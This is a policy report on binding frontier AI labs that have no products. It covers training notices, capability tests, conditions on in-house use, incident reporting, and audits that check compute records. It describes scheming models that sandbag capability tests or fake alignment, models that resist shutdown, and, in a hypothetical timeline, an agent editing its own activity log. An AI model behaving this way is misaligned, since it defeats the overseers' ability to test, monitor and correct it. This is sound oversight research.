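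Commerce sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Mondaq's summary, the rule would have applied to companies that conducted or planned a training run above 10^26 operations. Each report would have covered the past quarter and the next six months, so a lab that planned to start a run in August would have had to include it in its report for January to March. Commerce would then have sent detailed questions, and the lab would have had 30 days to answer them. A company that stopped doing such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

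Kwon and Casper point out that when labs are secretive, an agency doesn't know whom to ask. The rule would have partly solved this problem by requiring the company to come forward itself. Failure to comply could have brought civil and criminal penalties, according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

But the duty was only to report, and the section gave Commerce no power to stop a run. A lab that had run no dangerous-capability tests could have reported that it had no results. The reports would also have been confidential. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* called the proposal a good first step, but warned that a quarterly snapshot has limited use without more context.

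Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have finalized the quarterly rule. His own June 2026 order expands government oversight of frontier models only on a voluntary basis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### SB 1047 and duties before training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the forerunner of SB 53, would have done much more than collect information. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The test lab's run, at an estimated $280 million, would have exceeded both thresholds.

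| When | What the test lab would have owed |
|---|---|
| Before training starts | Protection against theft and misuse of the model; the ability to shut down training and every copy it controls; a written safety protocol, published with redactions and sent to the Attorney General |
| Before using the model for anything except training or evaluating it | An assessment of whether it could cause critical harm; safeguards; a way to trace the model's actions back to it |
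| Within 30 days of first using it that way | A signed statement of compliance for the Attorney General |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | A report to the Attorney General |
| Every year from 2026 | An independent audit, published with redactions |

A developer could not release a model, or use it for anything except training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause "critical harm." That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks, or from certain crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

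That restriction on use is the most important part of the bill for a lab without products. The exception covered only the training or evaluation of the model in question, not all the daily use that the test lab might have called "training". If staff used one model to build its successor, the lab would have had to assess the older model first. Code that a half-trained model wrote for the rest of its own training would probably have fallen within the exception.

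Legislators seem to have widened this restriction deliberately. In June 2024, *SB 1047* (2024), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described a version of the bill that required an assessment before any use but prohibited only commercial or public use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. By August, the prohibition also covered private use.

Other parts of the bill would also have covered a secretive lab better than SB 53 does. Theft of model weights counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. A lab that rented its chips could not have kept its training run entirely secret, because cloud companies had to find out whether a customer using enough computing power to train a covered model intended to do so, keep records for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request.

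The bill also based its main fines on the cost of training. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the test lab, the maximum would be $28 million and then $84 million, although it has no revenue. A few provisions still depended on there being a product. For example, the lab would have had to renew its statement of compliance each year only while the model was in commercial or public use.

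Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had staunchly resisted it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

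His first objection is good and applies to every compute threshold, including the one in SB 53, which he signed a year later. Acting on the second would make the law worse at covering labs without products. A rule based on where people use a system would probably exempt a lab whose only users are its own researchers, unless legislators treated AI research itself as a high-risk setting.

### Regulating the company by its research spending

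In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier AI laws should apply to whole companies rather than to particular models or uses. They suggested using a company's spending on AI research and development to decide whether the laws cover it.

Part of their argument is that many of the risks come from how a company works. Its security, its use of unreleased models and its response to warning signs affect every model it builds, so regulating these practices one model at a time makes little sense. Computing power is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do, because developers can greatly improve a model after its main training run. A company's total research budget includes that later training, along with experiments and salaries. A high spending threshold also leaves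 out academics and small start-ups, even if they do something clever with a powerful model that somebody else trained.

This reasoning suits a straight-shot lab well because such a lab spends nearly all its money on research. The threshold legislators choose would determine whether the test lab is covered. New York's abandoned $100 million threshold would have covered it.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government, proposes a much higher spending test. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

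The test lab passes the compute test and fails the revenue test, so everything depends on its spending. The training run alone, at $280 million, is not enough. But suppose the lab keeps the same 64,000 chips busy for a whole year, with experiments and in-house use after the run ends. At $2 an hour, they would cost

64,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $1.1 billion,

and the lab would be covered. If it gave up the chips after 90 days, it would not be, although it would have the same model. SSI doesn't publish its spending, but with about $8 billion raised it could afford to exceed the threshold for several years.

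A covered developer would have to publish a safety framework, and a risk report at least every six months. It would also have to protect its training infrastructure, report serious incidents and regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review. These duties would apply even before the developer released a model. However, no specific duty has to be met before a training run starts, and the risk reports need only include in-house models that are "substantially riskier". Anthropic presumably means riskier than the models a developer offers to customers. The test lab offers no models to customers, so it could dispute what its in-house models should be compared with.

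Enforcement would work less well against a lab without products. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for government power to block or deter dangerous deployments. The full framework sometimes uses "deploy" for in-house use too, so a regulator might be able to restrict such use, but the framework proposes no power to stop a training run. It would also scale civil penalties with global annual revenue. A lab with no revenue that met the spending test could therefore owe nothing, unless legislators added a minimum fine or based the penalty on spending.

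### OpenAI's blueprint and Amodei's essay

OpenAI published its own proposal on 2 June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The proposal is best known for seeking to require a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release, which a lab that released nothing would never have to undergo. CAISI would carry out the evaluations but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

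OpenAI also recognised that evaluations triggered by deployment might not tell governments enough, so it proposed periodic assessments by certified outsiders for developers above certain capability thresholds. The assessors would look at progress in automating AI research, highly capable internal deployments, model security and the company's monitoring of its own systems. This duty would suit the test lab well if the lab's models were above the thresholds, but OpenAI didn't say what the thresholds should be. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure progress towards self-improving AI, and that CAISI would develop one together with the companies it was measuring.

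Separately, "large frontier developers" would have to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress also copied those laws' definition of a large developer, the revenue test would exempt the test lab from the audits.

The blueprint could leave the test lab with fewer duties than it has now. OpenAI wanted the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, and it described incident reporting as a duty concerning "deployed models". Under SB 53, the test lab must report certain kinds of deception by a model that only its staff use. If Congress took OpenAI's wording literally and overrode California's law, that duty might disappear. Khan is also concerned that Congress could override the state laws years before the federal evaluations were ready.

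Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes embedded evaluators, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The evaluators can examine training and internal use, but only at companies that volunteer, so the test lab would have no obligation to admit them. Coordination on pace would be hard to sustain if a well-funded, secretive lab stayed out.

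### An international cap on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further than either company. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, has two limits on training:

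| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |

The test lab's run was 200 times the agreement's upper limit, so the agreement would prohibit another like it, whether or not the lab had customers. Training in secret would also be harder, because nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The lab has 64,000 chips, which is 4,000 times that number.

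The caps apply to training because a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. Governments would then have to supervise how people use it as well as what they train next, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. The agreement would generally let people keep using existing AI systems on monitored chips, but it would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence. The test lab might therefore be allowed to keep using its current model for ordinary work, but not for that research.

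Nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous, so the MIRI team deliberately chose a cautious upper limit, slightly below the estimated computation used to train models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24 operations). They admit that the agreement would sacrifice some benefits of AI and impose costs on industry, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. The agreement is still useful for comparison, as an example of a rule designed to stop a straight-shot lab from reaching its goal.

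### How the coverage tests compare

The test lab is a fairly easy case for a compute threshold because its training run was so large. A second imaginary company, the lean lab, is a harder case. It has found a way to train an equally capable model with 5×10^24 operations, a fortieth as many. On the same assumptions about chips, the final run costs only about $7 million. The lean lab spends $300 million a year, mainly on salaries and experiments, and has no revenue.

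| Coverage test | Includes the test lab? | Includes the lean lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | No | No |
| A training run above 10^26 operations | Yes | No |
| A training run above 10^25 operations | Yes | No |
| A training run above 10^24 operations | Yes | Yes |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Only if it keeps its chips busy most of the year | No |
| Research spending above $100 million a year | Yes | Yes |
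| A dangerous capability | Yes, if someone tests for it and finds it | The same |

A revenue test fails for both labs because it measures what a company sells. Its advantage is that companies already keep the figures.

Compute has the advantage that a lab can estimate it before a run starts, and the lab's cloud provider can often check the estimate. Its weakness grows with time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model needs C₀ operations today, then after t years an equally capable model needs

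C(t) = C₀ / 3^t,

and it falls below a threshold T after t = ln(C₀/T) / ln 3 years. A model like the test lab's, at 2×10^26 operations, would fall below 10^26 in about eight months, below 10^25 in 2.7 years and below 10^24 in 4.8 years. Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but they would gradually bring in smaller companies, then universities, and in the end perhaps people with ordinary computers.

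Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A lab that made a similar discovery could suddenly drop below the US threshold without telling anyone. This is one reason the MIRI team would restrict research as well as training. Such a discovery is also a realistic worry at SSI, whose founder claims to be using different methods from those he used at OpenAI.

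A spending test works better than a compute test for the lean lab because it includes the cost of finding the new method. The lab's final training run is cheap, but it depends on years of expensive experiments, which the EU's method of counting compute leaves out. A spending test also works before a lab has trained anything large.

Spending is a poor measure of what the money produced. A company could spend $1 billion a year on systems for self-driving cars that pose none of these risks, so a spending test needs a careful definition of the research that counts. The total also depends on accounting. A lab that buys its chips might record the whole cost in one year or spread it over five, and a lab that gets cheap computing power from an investor might appear to spend much less than that computing power is worth. Outsiders would need access to a private company's accounts to check the total,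 although a regulator could require an auditor to certify it, as tax authorities and stock exchanges often do.

Capability is closest to what people worry about. If a model can help build a biological weapon or do the work of a research team, the amount of computation used to train it matters little. But a capability test can't determine who must take precautions before training, because nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do. As under Magic's policy, the lab would also be testing its own unreleased models. A lab that never looks for a dangerous ability, or looks carelessly, may honestly report that it found none. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the computation needed for dangerous models falls.

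Legislators can join tests with "and" or "or", and the choice makes a large difference to what a rule covers. SB 1047 required both more than 10^26 operations and a cost of more than $100 million. On the assumptions used here, a run of just over 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, but if chips became 30% cheaper, the cost would fall below $100 million and the bill would no longer cover the model. From 2027, California could have changed the compute threshold by regulation, but could only have adjusted the cost threshold for inflation. Anthropic's framework has a similar gap. If the lean lab increased its spending to $2 billion a year, it would easily meet the spending test but remain exempt because its model took fewer than 10^25 operations.

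### The burden on research and on new companies

The main objection to rules that start at training is that they burden research and protect large companies from competition. A company with products can pay lawyers and auditors from its sales, while a new one has to use its investors' money. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's blueprint, whose audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups about to reach the frontier. Newsom likewise feared that SB 1047 would hold back useful innovation.

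The usual reply is that the thresholds are very high. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that SB 1047 covered only models with more than $100 million in computing costs, and that its risk assessments resembled procedures the developers already claimed to follow. Hinckley Allen reports that Commerce expected its quarterly rule to affect only a few "well-resourced technology companies". OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is also some evidence that such rules don't favor incumbents, though a company might oppose a rule that would hurt it even if the rule would hurt its rivals more.

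Complying with SB 1047 would strain the test lab's staff more than its budget. Suppose compliance took five people, at $1 million each a year. That is less than 2% of the cost of the lab's training run. But if the lab had about 50 employees, like SSI, those five would be a tenth of its staff, and some would have to understand the models well enough to test them. That would be a real loss for a small research company, and it is a reason to keep paperwork short.

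How much a rule slows research also depends on what it requires. Telling the government about a planned run, as under Executive Order 14110, doesn't delay it. SB 1047's assessment before internal use could hold up researchers who wanted to try a new model on their own code immediately. The MIRI agreement would stop much of the research, and its limit of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would require many university groups to move their work into monitored facilities. The objection that rules slow research is therefore weak against the executive order, reasonable against SB 1047 and plainly correct about the MIRI agreement. The agreement's supporters accept this because they think the alternative could be extinction.

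Rules can also favor new companies over incumbents. Current state laws already require less of a well-funded lab without sales than of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's billion-dollar spending test would reduce that advantage but not eliminate it. A new company could still train a model at twice California's compute threshold, use it in-house and have no obligations under the framework, as long as it kept the rest of its research budget small.

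## What a commitment on training and internal use would have to say

A lab that sells nothing still trains models and uses them internally, so a commitment that binds it has to set obligations that apply at training, at internal use or at the end of each quarter. The eight draft terms below are illustrations for this report, and no company or legislature has adopted them. They cover any lab that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations or spends more than $100 million a year on AI research, so staying under the compute threshold or having no revenue doesn't by itself exempt a lab. "The agency" means a government body that can keep secrets and has staff who understand the subject, such as CAISI. The same wording could go into a pledge, an investment contract or a law.

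### Notice and tests during training

> **Draft term on notice**
>
> At least 30 days before starting a training run of more than 10^25 operations, the lab will tell the agency how large the run will be, when and where it will take place, and what the lab expects the model to be able to do. It will give notice again each time the model's total training doubles.

With this term, the agency no longer has to find out for itself which labs a rule covers. Labs reserve chips months ahead, so 30 days' notice shouldn't delay anyone. The term's second sentence is meant for models that never stop learning, as SSI's is rumoured to do, because such a model might only ever have one training run.

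Rivals would like to know about a run well before its results appear, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so the notice should go only to the agency.

> **Draft term on tests**
>
> The lab will test for dangerous capabilities halfway through pretraining, at its end, and every 30 days during further training. If a model crosses a threshold, the lab will stop training it until it has added the safeguards it agreed with the agency for that threshold.

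Under the Seoul commitments, a lab could wait until the end of a training run to do its first test. A commitment that fixes test dates would prevent this. Monthly tests matter during reinforcement learning because OpenAI found that its prototype misbehaved more often as training went on.

Stix and colleagues would require, at a minimum, tests for scheming, because a scheming model could deliberately do badly on other tests, such as one of its knowledge of biological weapons, and make their results unreliable. They also expect that labs will eventually have to test whether their safeguards would still work if the tests missed a scheming model. They propose "coup evaluations", which researchers have yet to develop, to measure how able and willing a model is to help a few insiders seize power.

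Halfway through pretraining, a model may know a great deal but follow instructions badly, so a quick test can miss what the model could do after a little more training. The lab should therefore tell the agency how hard it tried to bring out each ability, because without that information a low score is only weak evidence that the ability is missing.

### Conditions on in-house use

California and New York left "extensive" in-house use undefined. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. They admit that regulators would find these facts hard to verify. A cap on the total computing power a model uses in-house would be easier to check, but it would track risk less closely.

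The draft uses access and autonomy, because an auditor can look up a model's permissions in the lab's own systems.

A draft term on in-house use could read: "Before staff use a model, the lab will meet the conditions for the greatest access and autonomy the model will have. Before increasing either, the lab will meet the stricter conditions for the new level."

| What the model may do in-house | What the lab must have first |
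|---|---|
| Answer questions, without tools | Results from the dangerous-capability tests |
| Write and run code in an isolated environment, for up to an hour without supervision | The same, plus scheming tests, complete activity logs and a safety case |
| Change training code or data, start training runs, or work unsupervised for longer | The same, plus approval from an outside board, and a person's approval of each change to another model's training |

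The one-hour limit is arbitrary, but Charnock and colleagues also measure autonomy by how long a model works without human steering, from seconds to days. Stix and colleagues suggest some of the strictest conditions, including a limit on the share of critical code that a model may write on its own. They also suggest borrowing from the controls on nuclear weapons, under which no one can act alone.

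The primer proposes that a new internal team test each model before staff use it and write up the results. A new independent board would then decide whether staff may use the model, who may use it and for what. Its members would be outside experts or, for the most dangerous systems, government officials. Staff and the government would also get a system card before internal use begins. At a lab of 50 people, the team might have two or three employees and the board three outsiders.

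Stix and colleagues accept that a company can overrule or dismiss such a board, and they cite OpenAI as a warning. Sutskever sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. A lab should therefore have to tell the agency whenever it overrules or replaces its board.

These checks needn't take months. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before staff used it widely, according to Charnock and colleagues. A day is very short for catching a model that hides its abilities, but the example shows that a company can pause for testing even when it is in a hurry.

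*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that a safety case include separate arguments about means, motive and opportunity. A lab can argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm, that it isn't inclined to, or that the lab's controls would stop it. The first argument weakens as models become more capable. The argument from controls is strongest when people regularly try to break them. Delaney and colleagues expect the argument about motive to matter most in the long run, although it is hard to make because models sometimes pretend to be aligned. A straight-shot lab would lose the first argument sooner than most, since its whole purpose is to build something more capable than people.

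### Reports by the calendar, and incidents

> *Draft term on reports:* The lab will report to the agency on its riskiest in-house models every 90 days, and within 14 days of any change that seriously weakens a safety case. It will publish a summary.

The 90 days come from Charnock and colleagues and the 14 days from Delaney and colleagues. Both are useful because a sudden jump in ability shouldn't wait for the end of the quarter, and many small changes can add up to a much riskier system even if none of them seems worth a report on its own. A report's length should depend on how much has changed, so a quiet quarter might need only a few pages.

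Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four questions:

- How do the in-house models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to them?
- What worrying behaviour does the lab watch for, and what will it do if it sees any?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

Delaney and colleagues add measures of how far a lab has automated its research, such as how much computing power it spends on experiments designed by AI models and how much on experiments designed by people. At a straight-shot lab, a sharp rise in computing power for AI-designed experiments could be the earliest sign that progress is about to speed up. They also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its conclusions and to explain why the lab left out any of the standard evidence.

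One part of their guide needs changing for a lab without products. They would cover an in-house system if it is riskier than anything the developer has released, and they judge it by the risk it adds to what is already publicly available. The test lab has released nothing, so the first comparison has no baseline. Comparing its models with other companies' products would work better, but the lab shouldn't be able to exempt its coding agent just by showing that it is no more capable than one OpenAI sells. The lab's agent could be used to change the lab's own training code, while OpenAI's customers can't use its agent to change OpenAI's.

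Researchers disagree about how much the public should see. Charnock and colleagues want a public summary, while Stix and colleagues would give the public only an outline of how a company governs its internal systems, partly because news of rapid progress could make rivals hurry. Charnock and colleagues share this worry, and note that a lab may avoid looking closely at its own practices if it has to publish what it finds. Under the draft, the details therefore go to the agency. Defences against insiders belong in a separate confidential annex, as Delaney and colleagues recommend, because a detailed account of them would help a thief. They also suggest that companies consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read a public report and learn from it.

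> *Draft term on incidents.* The lab will tell the agency within 72 hours of discovering that a model has deceived staff about its actions, got around a control or gained access nobody gave it, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It will do the same if anyone steals weights or copies them without permission. These duties apply even if nobody is harmed.

The last sentence closes SB 53's gap on stolen weights. Reports could flood the agency, because models in training find small ways around their instructions all the time. The lab could instead list minor cases in its next quarterly report, for which Delaney and colleagues want a deliberately low threshold.

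An agency also needs to know what to do with a serious report. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies and governments write emergency plans in advance, based on the safety case, and use them when an incident shows that part of the safety case was wrong. For the test lab, such a plan might name the person at its cloud provider who can cut off its access to chips at any hour.

### Weights, staff and the first release

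Under the draft term on security, no single person will be able to copy a model's weights or start a large training run, and the lab will reach security level 4 before it has a model that can replace a leading AI researcher.

Level 4 is the second highest on a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and means protection against most operations by the most capable state hackers. The deadline comes from Stix and colleagues, who also want to stop any employee from running large fine-tuning jobs unmonitored. Kwon and Casper point out that measures such as isolated networks and monitoring for insider threats are expensive and slow the work down, so a company in a race has a reason to delay them. But a secretive lab should mind this term least, since it protects the lab's only valuable asset.

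> *Draft term on staff:* Anyone who works at or with the lab may report a danger or a breach of these terms to the agency or to an independent channel. The lab will not punish them for doing so or use a confidentiality agreement against them.

"At or with" includes contractors, whom California left out of its whistleblower protections, and outside evaluators. Stix and colleagues would protect evaluators too, and they recommend an anonymous reporting channel run by an independent third party. Anonymity is hard to keep among 50 people, so auditors could also interview every employee once a year. Nobody would then stand out for asking to talk to the auditor, and 50 one-hour interviews would take an auditor a week or two.

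> *Draft term on the first release.* At least 60 days before anyone outside the lab first uses a model for their own purposes, the lab will give the agency access to test it, and will publish a system card and a plan for releasing the model in stages.

Without this term, the public might get only a few days' warning of a lab's most capable system yet. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in late August that a launch might come within days. The words "for their own purposes" would cover an investor who uses a preview for his own work, but not an evaluator.

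METR had only three weeks with GPT-5 before release, according to Delaney and colleagues, but the model had public predecessors to compare it with. A lab's first model has none, so 60 days seems reasonable. If the lab has kept to the other terms, it will already have most of the test results it needs for the card.

### How outsiders could check a lab of fifty people

Four kinds of outsider could check whether the lab keeps these promises. The table's entries for auditors follow *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what audits of different depths can find.

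| Who checks | What they can detect | What they cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| The agency, from confidential reports | Missed deadlines, contradictions between reports, problems the lab admits | A false report that is consistent with earlier ones |
| An auditor with several months' access | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas it samples | Hidden training runs, faults outside its sample, sophisticated fraud |
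| Inspectors from rival labs | Weak tests and implausible technical claims that a generalist might accept | Whatever the lab keeps out of their sight |
| Cloud providers, from their records | Roughly how much computing power the lab used, and when | What the chips were doing, and any chips from elsewhere |

Confidential reports are the cheapest method and the easiest to cheat. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the models, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because each report adds to a written record that someone may check later. This argument is less convincing for a lab that expects to have superintelligence before anyone checks the record.

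Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks testing a system and largely takes the company's word for everything else. At the second, auditors spend months and also examine internal records, conduct interviews and repeat some of the company's own tests. At the third, they watch the company continuously for years and could detect most hidden large training runs. The fourth adds surprise inspections and checks built into the chips, and is meant to catch a company determined to deceive. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the upper two levels not yet feasible, and guessed that with enough investment the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year.

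Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million a year. Even a $3 million audit would cost only about 1% as much as the test lab's training run. A small lab would also get more from a first-level audit, which normally reveals little about a company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues make an exception for a company that does almost nothing besides develop the audited system.

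A second-level audit can't find a hidden training run, so the auditor would need the cloud provider's records. If the test lab rents 64,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, then in a day they perform

64,000 × 4×10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2×10^24 operations,

or about 8×10^26 in a year. The auditor can compare that total with the runs and experiments in the lab's own logs. It would have trouble missing a second run the size of the first, which would take up a quarter of the year. But suppose the logs explain only 90% of the total, which might happen at an honest lab with untidy records. The missing tenth is 8×10^25 operations, enough for a run eight times the EU threshold. The lean lab's method needs only 5×10^24 operations, so on this cluster a run would take just over two days, and nobody would notice it from the provider's records.

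A chip rental company's records will also be incomplete if the lab buys its own chips or rents some from a second company. An auditor can ask for the lab's invoices and electricity bills, and the draft term on notice requires the lab to say where each run will take place. A lab that lied about this would need its engineers and accountant to stay silent, which is one reason the term on staff matters.

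Inspection between labs is the least developed of the four methods. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for alignment in 2025, but those models were public and accessible over the internet. OpenAI has a motive to go further, since it wants to know what standards other labs keep. SSI would have an equally strong motive to refuse, because visiting researchers would remember any good ideas they saw there.

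Companies planning a merger face the same problem of showing secrets to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues describe how these companies use "clean teams", people who may see a competitor's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would be useful. A small research lab might do better with a neutral evaluator that hires former employees of several labs after a waiting period. They would know what to look for but would no longer work for a rival.

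A clean audit can also give false assurance. METR acknowledged that it depended on good relations with the four companies it reviewed, so it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Auditors should therefore state how deeply they looked and what they could have missed. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the underlying facts change.

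Limited access can still be very useful. A METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic presumably didn't know about them, even though it had more people looking than a lab of 50 would.

### Why a lab without customers would agree

Customers can leave a company they don't trust, and Brundage and colleagues hope that government buyers and insurers will also push companies towards audits. A lab that sells nothing has no customers or government contracts to lose, and perhaps no need for insurance against harm to customers. Pressure on it would have to come from its chip suppliers, its funders, its staff or the law.

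SSI let Nvidia see its research before Nvidia invested, so it is willing to show its work to an outsider when it gets something it wants in return. Nvidia sells chips to many of SSI's rivals, so SSI accepted some risk that its ideas would leak. This weakens the argument that a lab whose only asset is its research can never show it to an outsider. An evaluator with no business in AI would pose a smaller risk than Nvidia did.

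But nothing in the SSI and NVIDIA announcement suggests that Nvidia reviewed the research for safety. The announcement says that SSI is working towards a "robustly aligned" AI but mentions no test of that claim. The stated aims are to speed up SSI's growth and to improve Nvidia's computing platforms. An investor wants to know whether the research will work and what it might be worth, and would welcome a model that can do a month of research unaided. A safety reviewer would ask what happens when such a model resists being switched off. Nvidia also profits from selling SSI more chips and has no known duty to tell anyone what it saw. It examined the research before a tenfold increase in computing power, so its findings may not hold for whatever SSI trains next.

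Nvidia could still use its influence as a supplier, which is greatest before it hands over the chips. If it delivers them in stages, it could make each stage depend on an audit. A cloud provider keeps its influence for longer because it can end a contract. It could easily add the draft's terms about notice and computing records to its standard conditions. But neither has much commercial reason to impose such conditions, and a customer who dislikes them can go to a competitor. Suppliers would be more likely to impose them if they acted together or if a law applied to all of them.

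Investors have similar influence each time the lab needs money. They could require an annual audit and an outside member on the board that approves in-house use. They also have a financial reason to do so, since a lab that loses control of a model or has its weights stolen may quickly become worthless. But competition among investors weakens their influence. When several firms want to invest in a famous scientist's company, the one that asks for a safety audit may lose its place to one that doesn't.

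However, Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia have each backed both SSI and Thinking Machines Lab, so a standard clause in their investment agreements would cover a large share of the money invested in neolabs. SiliconANGLE also lists Alphabet among SSI's backers. Alphabet rents out computing power through Google Cloud and owns Google DeepMind, which publishes a safety framework. As a part-owner, Alphabet could reasonably ask SSI to publish one too, but it also competes with SSI, so SSI would have good reason to want someone else to check its compliance.

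Staff may have more influence than any investor. If ten researchers at a lab of 50 said they would leave unless it adopted the terms, the lab would probably agree, because it couldn't replace them quickly. But employees who own shares in a company worth $32 billion have a lot to lose by confronting management.

Founders who are sincere about safety also have a reason to agree to an audit. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions depends on evidence of those precautions, which a lab that discloses nothing doesn't provide. If SSI let an auditor in, it could give its rivals a reason to be more careful, which it can't do by keeping its precautions private.

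Governments can offer help in return. Stix and colleagues mention physical protection for data centres, advice on threats, quicker permits and access to energy. A lab of 50 people that has to defend its model weights against foreign intelligence services would badly need the first two.

If none of this is enough, only a law can require a lab to take part, and the law needs the right penalties. Kwon and Casper list three: fines scaled to revenue, a ban on releasing products until the company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their internal systems. A fine scaled to revenue would be zero at a lab without revenue, and a ban on releases wouldn't deter a lab that plans no products. Personal liability would work at any lab, and it would probably be a stronger deterrent at a small one, where the chief executive can hardly claim not to have known.

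### The test lab's year under the draft terms

Suppose the test lab adopts the terms on 1 January 2027, with its training run of 2×10^26 operations still ahead of it.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the lab does under the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | It is ready to train | Gives the agency notice of a 90-day run |
| 1 March | Pretraining starts | Protects the weights so that nobody can copy them alone |
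| 1 April | 90 days have passed | Sends its first report, mostly on plans and security |
| 15 April | The run is half finished | Tests the model, which crosses no threshold |
| 30 May | Pretraining ends | Tests again, then starts reinforcement learning |
| 14 June | Staff want a coding agent | Writes a safety case and allows an hour's unsupervised work in an isolated environment |
| 30 June | The second report is due | Reports on its first model in use |
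| 29 July | A monthly test shows that the model can do a month-long research project | Stops training the model |
| 12 August | 14 days have passed | Sends a new safety case |
| 26 August | The agreed safeguards are ready | Resumes training |
| 20 September | Researchers want the model to start training runs itself | Asks the outside board, which allows small runs only |
| 28 September | The third report is due | Reports that AI now designs a third of its experiments |
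| 12 October | Staff find that an agent edited its own activity log | Tells the agency by 15 October |
| 30 November | The annual audit ends | Has to explain a tenth of its computing power, which the auditor couldn't account for |
| 1 December | An investor asks to use the model in his own work | Starts the 60-day process for a first release, so he must wait until 30 January 2028 |
| 27 December | The fourth report is due | Reports on the year's changes and the audit |

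The paperwork is a modest burden. If it takes three people at $1 million each, plus $1 million for the audit, it costs about 1.4% as much as the training run. But three people are 6% of a staff of 50, and the lab can't hire good testers as easily as it can rent chips. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come at the start, but they are describing companies that already write system cards and safety cases. The test lab has never written either, so its first year would be harder.

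The four-week pause could cost far more. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 64,000 chips idle would waste about $86 million. The lab would presumably use them for other experiments or to test its safeguards, which would reduce the loss, but it would still lose four weeks relative to its rivals. A commitment that never causes losses on this scale probably isn't preventing the lab from doing anything.

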